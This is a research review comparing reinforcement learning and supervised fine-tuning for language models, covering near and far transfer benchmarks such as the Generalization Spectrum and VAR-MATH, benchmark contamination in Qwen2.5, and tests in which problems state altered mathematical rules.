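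These experiments used SFT on problems written by a language model, and RL could behave differently. Goudarzi and colleagues also used a different encoder from Chen and colleagues, but the weakness probably isn't specific to one encoder. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) embedded short statements about the work done by a heat engine, and the statements grouped largely by phrasing and little by their physics. A researcher who sorts problems by embedding distance may therefore be sorting them mainly by subject and wording. The farthest bin could then contain many problems that can be solved with a familiar method, and the nearest bin could contain problems that need an unfamiliar one.

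Other definitions of distance are somewhat less general but have a clearer meaning. Researchers can use a known boundary, such as another language or school subject, which is easy to state but doesn't show degrees of distance. They can label problems by solution method, as Goudarzi and colleagues did, although this takes careful checking because many problems can be solved in more than one way. They can also make each test problem by altering a training problem in a specified way, so that the alteration determines the distance and no encoder is needed.

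## Variants of each training problem at increasing distance

*The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, defines distance by what a test problem shares with a particular training problem. The study trained a language model on 64 programming problems, then tested it on four problems at increasing distance from each one. The nearest is the same problem in another programming language, and the farthest is an unrelated problem.

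Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL turns memory of the training problems into success on similar ones more efficiently than SFT, and that its benefits also extend further from those problems. RL beat SFT in most of their comparisons, but the scores show less clearly where its advantage lies and what causes it.

### One problem at five distances

A competitive programming problem consists of a story, exact rules for the input and output, and a set of hidden tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test within a time limit. Zhang and colleagues list four things a test problem can share with a training problem, which they call the seed: the programming language, the story, the executable specification (the input and output rules, the tests and the algorithm that solves them) and the broad family of algorithms. Each level of distance removes one more of them.

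| Level | Still shared with the seed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Everything | Escape from a video-game maze, in Python |
| D1 | Narrative, specification, family | The same maze, in C++ |
| D2 | Specification, family | A trolley on two railway lines |
| D3 | Family | Bus routes between cities |
| D4 | Nothing by design | Paths in a tree with an extra edge |

The seed in this example is a maze with two rows and up to 100,000 columns. A girl starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. One cell at a time turns from ground to lava or back, and after every change the program must print whether she can still reach it. Searching the whole maze each time would be too slow. Lava blocks the way only when it occupies a cell in each row, in the same column or in neighbouring ones. A fast solution therefore counts these blocking pairs, updates the count after every change, and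 prints "Yes" whenever it is zero.

At D1 the model gets the same text but has to write the program in C++. At D2 the maze becomes a pair of parallel railway lines, the lava becomes segments closed for maintenance, and a trolley has to reach its depot. The input, the limits and the tests stay the same, so the old program would still pass. At D3 the task is to find the smallest number of buses that connect two cities. This is also a graph problem, but counting blocking pairs doesn't help. At D4 the task is to determine whether a tree (a network without loops) contains a path of exactly *k* steps after someone adds an edge.

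The D4 example is a graph problem too. Zhang and colleagues drew the D4 problems at random, and about 17% share a category with their seed by chance. The D3 problems may not be much closer to their seeds, because a match requires only one shared family, and the most common families were as broad as "data structures" and "greedy". Two problems from such a family can need quite different methods, and transfer depended on method in Goudarzi and colleagues' experiments.

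It is also unclear whether D2 is farther from the seed than D1. The definition of D2 changes both the language and the story, but the researchers wrote in a hint for D2 that only the problem description differs, which suggests that the model answered in Python. If so, D1 and D2 are two separate changes to the seed, and neither is clearly farther away.

Making the D2 problems took the most work. GPT-5.2 first solved the original problem, then wrote a new story for it. Gemini 3 Pro checked that the original solution and tests still applied. About 85% of the new problems passed this check on the first try, and the researchers regenerated the rest. Gemini also solved each new problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original tests. The researchers read a tenth of the results themselves.

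The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each seed had to be hard but solvable for this model, meaning that its programs passed fewer than 60% of the problem's tests on average and at least one of eight attempts was fully correct. The D3 and D4 problems went through the same filter. The benchmark has 64 problems at each of the four transfer levels, for a total of 256, and the model made eight attempts at each problem.

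The researchers chose recent problems to limit contamination, but not all of them are very recent. SPyofgame (2020) asked other programmers about the maze problem in *How to solve (1292A — NEKO's Maze Game) using DSU*, posted in March 2020, long before the starting model existed. That model solved the seeds only 26% of the time, so it is unlikely to have memorised them all. But training may have helped it recall solutions it had partly memorised.

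### Gains along the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues measure pass@1 at each level before and after training. The gain at level *i* is the difference, and the normalised gain divides it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain(i) = gain(i) / (1 − starting model's pass@1 at Di)

Two summary figures combine the levels. The area under the spectrum (AUS) is the average of the four transfer gains:

AUS = (gain(1) + gain(2) + gain(3) + gain(4)) / 4

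The near-far gap is the average normalised gain at D1 and D2, minus the average normalised gain at D3 and D4.

When RL had raised the D0 score to about 0.6, the gains on D1 to D4 were 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.13. The AUS is their sum divided by four, 0.62 / 4 = 0.155. The normalised gains were 39.0%, 13.6%, 12.3% and 16.8%. The near average (D1 and D2) is 26.3% and the far average (D3 and D4) is 14.55%, a gap of about 11.7 percentage points.

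The AUS is an average, so it discards the shape of the profile. The gap keeps some of the shape but is easy to misread, because a small gap can mean either that a method transfers far or that it barely transfers at all. At a D0 score of about 0.4, RL had a gap of only 4.2 points but an AUS of just 0.05. The four gains are more informative than either summary and take up little more space.

### Comparing methods at equal recall

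A model that has learned more about the seeds has more to transfer. During training, RL's score on the seeds rose from 26% to 80%, and its D1 score rose from 24% to 72%. SFT learned the seeds more slowly, reaching only 69% after 1,900 steps. Comparing the final models would therefore not separate how much each method had memorised from how well that memory transferred.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with what they call matched-memorisation comparison. They save copies of the model throughout training, test each one on D0, and compare methods only between copies with similar D0 scores. The table gives pass@1 in per cent at a D0 score of about 60%. It includes several variants of the two methods, as well as in-context learning, where the prompt contains a solved seed and the model's parameters do not change.

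| Method | Training steps | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 250 | 60 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| RL (GRPO) | 170 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| GRPO with pseudocode hints | 70 | 60 | 57 | 38 | 23 | 27 |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |
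| In-context learning, matching seed | – | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

RL beat SFT, which used reference solutions, at all four transfer levels, by 13, 7, 14 and 13 points. It was also ahead at every level when both had D0 scores of about 50% or 70%. At about 40%, SFT did better on D1 (41% against 34%), so RL's advantage in the new language appeared only with further training. As SFT's recall rose from 42% to 69%, its D1 score rose only from 41% to 44%, so almost nothing it learned about the seeds in that period transferred beyond them.

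The D4 column complicates the claim that RL converts memory into near transfer more efficiently. RL gained 13 points on unrelated problems, which memory of particular seeds can't explain, and presumably the same general improvement accounts for part of its gain at every other level. Subtracting the D4 gain from the D1 gain leaves 17 points for both RL (30 − 13) and SFT (17 − 0). At a recall of about 70%, it leaves 26 for RL and 22 for SFT. This correction is rough, because a general improvement need not add the same amount at every level, but it suggests that much of RL's lead came from becoming better at programming problems in general, which SFT did not.

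The results on the reworded problems also show no sign at this stage that practising on the maze helped with the railway in particular. RL raised scores on them by 10 points, slightly less than on unrelated problems, though a difference that small means little with only 64 problems per level. A sign of this specific benefit appeared only at a recall of 80%, where the gain was 21 points at D2 and 15 at D4.

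### What matched recall leaves unequal

SFT and RL can reach the same score on D0 from different training data. SFT used one reference solution per problem, while RL had generated and checked about 87,000 answers by step 170, if each batch covered all 64 seeds.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL with SFT on different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on twelve other reasoning tasks, which RL raised from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL. With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL's score. SFT matched that score when about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added, to equal the total number of answers RL had produced, and the best version of SFT beat RL.

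This weakens the claim in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). However, 90% of the data for the best SFT model came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT could have replaced RL. The scores may also partly reflect answer format, since the starting model got 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

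The choice of checkpoint also matters, because a comparison that stops early can miss later gains. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT on long mathematical solutions often made models worse at other subjects before making them better. Qwen3-14B had improved little outside mathematics after one pass through the data, but after eight passes its score on a graduate-level science test had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

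*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the opposite. SFT's out-of-distribution accuracy peaked and then fell while the training loss kept improving. The Generalization Spectrum experiment looks more like this case, with SFT's D4 score at 19% at step 100, 26% at step 500 and 20% at step 1,900. With 64 problems and a batch size of 64, each step was a full pass through the data, so the model was trained on the same solutions far more often than in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Matching at high recall probably measures SFT after its peak.

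### Why SFT on reference solutions transferred less

To explain the failures, Zhang and colleagues examined the failed programs. On D1, an average of 17.6% of the SFT models' C++ programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% for RL. They think SFT damages the model's C++ because it imitates the surface of Python solutions.

The 12-point difference is nearly as large as RL's 13-point lead on D1, but something else must account for much of that lead. The SFT variant trained on the model's own correct answers scored 40% on D1, no better than ordinary SFT, even though only 6.8% of its programs failed to compile. Imitating Python solutions does still cause compile errors.

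The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the failed attempts on D2 by cause. The table gives the number of failures in which the model chose the wrong kind of algorithm.

| Model | D0 (original story) | D2 (new story) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 116 | 177 |
| SFT | 62 | 172 |
| RL | 44 | 125 |

Both methods taught the model to pick suitable algorithms for the seed problems. After the rewording, SFT's improvement almost vanished, while RL kept most of its improvement. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the SFT model had learned to recognise the original text and that the RL model had learned more about the structure of the problems. The result supports the claim about SFT quite well. The claim about RL needs the same count for the D4 problems, which the analysis does not include. If the RL model also chose better algorithms for these unrelated problems, its improvement on D2 would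 be part of a general improvement.

The source of the training solutions seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL, at least for distant problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct answers, came within 4 points of RL on D3 and D4. At a recall of about 70%, the difference was 1 point. SFT on solutions from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, did worst, with 17% on D3 and 14% on D4. Results were worse when the solutions had higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable they were under the starting model. Perplexity was 1.30 for the model's own answers, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for GPT-OSS-20B's.

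Earlier work on forgetting found something similar. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL and SFT models that were equally good at a new task and found that RL preserved old abilities better. When they trained an SFT model on answers from the RL model, the difference disappeared. How much a model forgot depended on how far training had shifted its output probabilities on the new task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, gives a possible reason. In its simplified setting, RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated.

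On D1, RL beat SFT that used the model's own answers by 14 points, so RL's lead there is harder to attribute to the source of the answers.

### Faster training with hints

Some researchers add a hint during training and remove it for the test, to get a training signal from problems that the model always fails. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of hint, a pseudocode outline of the solution and a short statement of the key idea. The model reached 60% recall at step 70 with the outline and at step 60 with the key idea, compared with step 170 without hints. With hints, it did about as well as plain GRPO on D1 and D2 but scored 10 or 11 points lower on D3 and 6 to 8 points lower on D4. They conclude that hints help the model learn the seeds faster but make it generalise less far from them.

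The matching makes the hints look worse than they were, because a model with hints had trained for only a third as long when it entered the comparison. At step 60, plain GRPO scored 24% on D3 and 29% on D4, almost the same as the model with key-idea hints (22% and 29%), which was already far ahead on D0 and D1. Around step 110 to 120, the two were still equal on D4, at 30%, but the hinted model was 12 points behind on D3. So hints sped up progress on the seeds and their close variants, but not on distant problems. Whether they also did harm depends on whether the models are compared at equal recall or at equal training steps.

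Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why success with a hint may not survive its removal. They define hint reliance as

reliance = log P(answer | problem and hint) − log P(answer | problem)

averaged over the correct answers. They then prove that the success rate without the hint is at least the success rate with it, multiplied by e^−reliance. If a model succeeds half the time with a hint and the reliance is 3, the guarantee is only 0.5 × e^−3, or about 2.5%. A suggestion to try factoring an expression leaves the model to produce steps that it might have found anyway. A hint that contains the factored expression does the work for it, and the resulting answer would be very unlikely without the hint.

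Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints that the first would not rely on heavily, and used them only on problems where every attempt had failed. After training on mathematics, their 7B model averaged 51.0% on two tests from outside mathematics, compared with 47.4% for plain GRPO. Without the penalty on reliance, it still averaged 49.2%. Hints therefore don't always narrow transfer. They may have been less useful in the Generalization Spectrum experiment because the starting model could already solve each seed problem some of the time.

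### A solved example in the prompt

In-context learning shows how well a model can use a solved problem without storing anything in its parameters. With the matching seed in the prompt, the model solved 63% of the reworded problems, far more than after any kind of training at similar recall. On D3 and D4 it did worse than with no example. (The paper gives both 17% and 10% for D3 in what appears to be the same setup.) A randomly chosen seed lowered the scores at every level.

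This is an unusual kind of recall, because the model succeeded only 65% of the time even with a correct program for the same problem in its prompt. It evidently did not just copy. This score and RL's D0 score of about 60% measure different things, though they are convenient to compare.

The method also depends on finding the right example. When a language model read all 64 seeds in full, it picked the correct one for every D2 problem. A search by text embeddings found it for only 47.5%, and the D2 score fell to 44%. On D3, neither the model nor the search found the seed that the researchers had paired with the problem. Adding pseudocode and a note that the solution logic was identical to the examples raised the D2 score from 64.4% to 80.1%, but nothing helped on D3 and D4, where the pairing was less close.

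Other experiments disagree about how in-context learning compares with training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models made-up facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the models could reverse or combine them. With the same data, models usually did better when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages defined by a grammar. Fine-tuning was better on new strings from the training language, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. In-context learning also varied a lot across their 18 models, so one model's results are weak evidence about the method in general.

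The drop on D3 and D4 may not be inevitable either. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) reports that retrieving similar solved problems consistently improved results in competitive programming. A larger library is more likely than a set of 64 seeds to contain a truly similar problem.

### Difficulty, scale and other subjects

The levels differ in difficulty as well as distance. The average problem rating on Codeforces, the contest website that supplied the problems, rises from 1706 at D0 to 1736 at D2 (an estimate by GPT-5), 1905 at D3 and 2076 at D4. Under the rating formula, a contestant with a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1706 has about an 11% chance of solving one rated 2076. A smaller gain at D4 could therefore reflect harder problems.

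The difference is much smaller for the model. Before training, it scored between 22% and 29% at every level because all the problems had passed the same filter. The comparison is therefore fairer than the ratings suggest, though training may still help more on some problems than on others with the same pass rate. The starting score was highest on the D2 problems, possibly because of the rewording. *StoryCoder* (2026) found that rewriting programming problems as coherent narratives improved models' results without any training. Measuring gains from each level's baseline corrects for most of the difference in starting scores.

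The number of seeds had a larger effect on the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 seeds and found that RL still beat SFT on D1 and, by less, on D2, but the methods converged on D3 and D4. On problems that the starting model had failed in all 32 attempts, RL's lead was again mostly at D1 and D2. They present these results as evidence that the profiles are stable, but a large part of the original finding was the 13- and 14-point leads on distant problems, which did not persist with 256 seeds.

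RL's advantage looked mostly like a general improvement with 64 seeds, but with 256 it looks confined to problems similar to the training problems, which fits the claim about near transfer much better. The larger experiment deserves more weight because it has four times as many test problems. But its models also trained on more problems, and SFT may do less damage when it has more solutions to learn from. It is uncertain, at best, whether RL has a lasting advantage on distant problems.

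A replication on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, shows a third pattern. At a recall of about 50%, RL led SFT by 13% to 6% on D1, 25% to 20% on D2, 18% to 11% on D3 and 9% to 7% on D4. RL's lead is as large on D3 as on D1, although Zhang and colleagues describe the distant results as converging. The starting model also solved only 2% of the D1 problems, so for this model D1 mainly tests C++. The replication supports RL's advantage over SFT on reference solutions but doesn't settle how that advantage changes with distance.

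All five levels reward a model for applying what it learned, but none detects a model that applies it when it shouldn't. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) does the reverse of D2 by changing one central piece of logic in a program and writing a new problem that looks almost the same as the old one. Most of the rewritten problems were about as hard as the originals, so a model that fails them has probably fallen back on the familiar solution.

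Zhang and colleagues expect their framework to work in other subjects but have tested it only on programming. Mathematics has no obvious counterpart to D1, and D2 would be less strict because a model could get a single number right from memory, whereas a program has to pass many tests. For example, a problem asking how many whole numbers divide 360 could be reworded to ask how many ways 360 chairs can be arranged in equal rows, but the answer would still be 24.

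## Changed numbers, changed rules and contaminated test sets

If we change the question about the divisors of 360 to use 400 instead, the method stays the same but the answer changes from 24 to 15, so a memorised answer no longer helps. A more drastic test changes a rule of mathematics, so the familiar method fails too. Both kinds of test are meant to distinguish solving a problem from remembering it, which is especially important when a model may have seen the test problems before.

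### Competition problems as templates

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, rewrote three sets of American competition problems as templates: AMC 2023 (40 problems) and the harder AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (30 each). For each problem, they replaced some of the numbers with variables, chose a range of values, and worked out a formula for the answer by hand.

In one AIME 2024 problem, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10 and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers match, and the grand prize if all four do. The problem asks for the chance that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. The template replaces 10 with n, which can be anything from 10 to 20. One draw matches all four of her numbers, 4(n − 4) draws match three, and 3(n − 4)(n − 5) match two. The chance is 1 divided by the sum of these, and the required answer is the numerator plus the denominator:

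(3n − 11)(n − 4) + 2

This gives 116 for the original problem and 202 for n = 12.

Yao and colleagues converted 86 of the 100 problems into templates, with up to five instances of each. A model could still answer some templates from memory, because their answers don't change with the numbers. This is true of three of the eleven templates in one of the paper's lists, including one where the answer is an angle that is always 45 degrees.

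They score a template with K instances in two ways:

loose score = number of instances solved / K

strict score = 1 if the model solves all K instances, otherwise 0

The open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters answered every instance 16 times. The researchers scored one randomly drawn answer per instance, repeated this many times and averaged the scores. The table gives selected results in per cent. The last two models were among the strongest available in mid-2025.

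| Model | AMC 2023, original | Loose | Strict | AIME 2025, original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no RL) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 | 52.2 | 33.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 15.0 |
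| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (no RL) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues report in their abstract that RL-trained models lost on average 47.9% of their score on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. They take this as a sign that some RL methods lead models to learn superficial heuristics tied to particular numbers. But these averages are for the 7B models and include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no RL and lost 94.5%, 70% and 100%. The five RL-tuned 7B models lost on average 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

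### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

Those losses compare an ordinary average with the strict score, which is a much harder standard. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any instance, whatever the numbers, and its successes are independent. Its chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so its strict score would be 59% lower than its original score even though changing the numbers made no difference.

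Real models lose less than this because their successes cluster on certain problems. Light-R1 had a loose score of 75.8% on AMC 2023. If it had a 75.8% chance of solving each instance, its strict score would be about 25%, but its actual strict score was 54.9%. The model evidently solves some templates nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The loose score has no such penalty, and on that measure the five RL-tuned 7B models lost only 10% to 14% on average, so most of the headline fall comes from requiring all five answers to be right. A better baseline for the strict score would be to give the model the original problem five times and award credit only if it is right every time. VAR-MATH doesn't include this comparison, so its strict scores can't separate sensitivity to changed numbers from ordinary inconsistency. They are still useful to someone who needs a reliable model.

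The table also shows roughly what happened to the gains from RL when the problems were changed. Oat-Zero led Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.7 points on the original AMC problems and by 31.7 points, in the loose score, on the changed ones. All five RL-tuned 7B models had larger leads on the changed AMC problems than on the originals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not the exact starting model for all of them, and some leads shrank on the other tests (on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero's fell from 23.2 to 14.4 points). But the results give little support to the idea that RL mainly taught these models to handle particular numbers.

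New numbers can also make a problem harder. GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark, has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. Its creators reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each question its own baseline difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in four of the eight cases.

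With only 100 original questions to compare with, a real fall could still come out as non-significant. The models were also fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Even so, the problem with larger numbers probably affects other template benchmarks. One VAR-MATH template takes a sum of cubes that originally stopped at 18³ and extends it to as far as 38³, which leaves the method unchanged but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

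### Contamination in Qwen2.5

Many experiments on RL for language models use Qwen2.5. In some of them, training improved the model's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong, but the same training did little for Llama models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5 had memorised problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered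 2% correctly. These results are strong evidence of contamination, because mathematical skill alone would not let a model guess the exact wording of half the problems in a test.

For a clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with between 1 and 20 steps. They called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on 700 five-step problems and, in a separate run, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. Exact matches were too rare to provide a useful training signal, because many answers have long decimals. They therefore gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct answer was b:

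reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 50.2 when the correct one is 50 scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.002, or 0.898.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought at most marginal improvement, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

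They also explain how this could happen. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, in their example to within 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect, and random rewards then tend to make already very likely tokens even more likely. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the bias mostly disappears.

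The evidence of contamination is more convincing than the explanation of the random-reward results. The clipping mechanism would strengthen anything the model was confident about, including habits it had properly learned. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 by testing long decimal arithmetic and giving partial credit. Testing a model trained with random rewards on new competition problems would be a closer comparison. In the MATH-500 experiment, part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score.

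In most RL studies, a higher score on a contaminated benchmark has at least two possible causes. RL may have made the model better at mathematics, or better at producing solutions it had already seen. The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' OPG experiments on MATH. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated problems and, where possible, on several model families.

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the score drops in VAR-MATH. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 42% of a set of AMC problems but none of the AIME 2025 problems. If memorisation were the main cause of the drops, the RL-tuned models should have lost much more on AMC 2023 than on AIME 2025. But their loose scores fell by an average of about 10% on both, although the AIME scores are so low that this comparison is imprecise.

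### Detecting problems seen during RL

Asking a model to complete the text of a test problem detects contamination when the model learned that text in pretraining. RL reinforces the model's own answers and never trains it to reproduce the question, so a model could have practised a test problem thousands of times in RL without being able to recite it.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, looked for signs that a problem had been used in training by measuring how much a model's answers vary. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL, its answers to the same problem became more alike, especially in the algebra. This also happened on new problems, but less strongly than on the training problems.

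Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, turns this difference into a score in four steps:

1. Sample 32 answers to the problem.
2. For every pair of answers, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one.
3. For each answer, keep the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances.

A low score suggests that the model was trained on the problem during RL. The detector needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose parameters and token probabilities are secret.

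The researchers measured the detector's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.50. The detector averaged 0.70 across eight models, with a range from 0.57 to 0.80, while the best of the older methods averaged 0.60. Paraphrasing the problems made little difference, lowering the AUC for one model from 0.72 to 0.71. For a model trained on both mathematics and programming, the AUC was 0.80 on mathematics and 0.69 on programming.

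An AUC of 0.70 is too low to determine reliably whether a model has seen a particular problem. If the scores for training problems and new problems follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of new problems would catch only about 29% of the training problems. The detector is better suited to comparing whole benchmarks.

For the four publicly released models, the known training problems came from the RL datasets and the new ones from AIME, MATH-500 and other tests. The two groups may differ in difficulty, which could also affect how varied the answers are. The average AUC was slightly lower, at 0.68, for four more models from a controlled contamination benchmark. In another experiment, on GSM8K, the detector worked better on problems with weaker signs of pretraining contamination, so it is less reliable on heavily contaminated benchmarks.

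### Following a false rule

A model can still use a familiar method when only the numbers in a problem change. Chen and colleagues went further and had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a rule that each MATH problem relied on, invent a false replacement, and write a new problem and solution. The new problem states the false rule, and the model being tested has to follow it.

One example asks the model to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0, with addition and subtraction done before multiplication and division. Under this order, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The RL-tuned model used the ordinary order, calculated the numerator as 3 × 0 − 2 = −2, and answered 1. Another problem changes the formula for counting divisors so that it adds terms instead of multiplying them, and 12 has 5 divisors instead of 6. The model again used the ordinary formula.

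The RL-tuned 7B model's score fell from 74.80% on ordinary problems to 41.20% on the altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.20% to 36.00%. Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge and does not reason flexibly. That claim is too strong, because the 7B model correctly followed the false rule in about two out of five problems.

More importantly, they do not report how the starting models did on this test. If the 7B starting model scored, say, 30% on the altered problems, RL made it better at following unfamiliar rules, but if it scored 60%, RL made it worse. The published figures fit either case, so the fall can't be attributed to RL. The model had learned the ordinary order of operations long before RL began, and any model that has learned it might keep applying it when the rules change.

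Flawed problems account for some of the errors, but probably not most. Three doctoral students specialising in language models checked 50 randomly chosen items and judged 93.34% unambiguous and 94.67% solvable. Even if the model failed every ambiguous or unsolvable item, that would explain at most about 12 points of the 33.6-point fall. However, the students did not check whether Gemini's answers were correct. One published example defines speed as time divided by distance and gives the answer as 1/60 km/h, which has the right number but the wrong unit.

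The accuracy figures also don't show how often the model went back to the ordinary rule and how often it made some other mistake. In a similar test, where the model has to infer a changed arithmetic rule from examples, *MatheMagic* (2025) counts the answers that would have been correct in standard arithmetic. Smaller models kept giving such answers even after many examples, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 adapted only partly. Chen and colleagues' test could use the same count, since most of its problems presumably have a known answer under the ordinary rule.

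In a follow-up, *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding the final answer with process supervision, which rewards individual steps. They used 472 solvable problems and averaged the results of five runs.

| Model | Reward | Ordinary rules | False rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.01% | 38.14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steps | 69.92% | 58.69% |
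| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.24% | 43.64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steps | 81.06% | 73.35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.44% | 22.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | Steps | 47.80% | 36.78% |

Models rewarded for final answers and models rewarded for steps scored similarly under ordinary rules but very differently under false ones. A test with only ordinary problems would have missed nearly all of this difference, which is a good argument for including changed rules. The difference also suggests that training with rewards doesn't inevitably cause a large fall in scores when the rules change. But the results again leave out the starting models, so we can't tell whether rewarding final answers lowered scores under false rules or rewarding steps raised them.

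Under false rules, the 3B and 7B models kept almost the same share of their ordinary scores, 56% and 55% respectively. The 7B model lost more points, 35.60 compared with 29.87, but it started from a higher score. The follow-up also suggests that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts, but the larger fall in points gives little support for this when the proportions are so close.

### Newer models

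Changing names and numbers now has little effect on strong models, at least on easy problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and on the originals they were based on. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the changed versions, and for 1.8% of the problems it solved the original but not the changed version. Having it write a program instead did not help, as accuracy fell by 1.7 points and the share of problems solved only in their original form was 3.1%.

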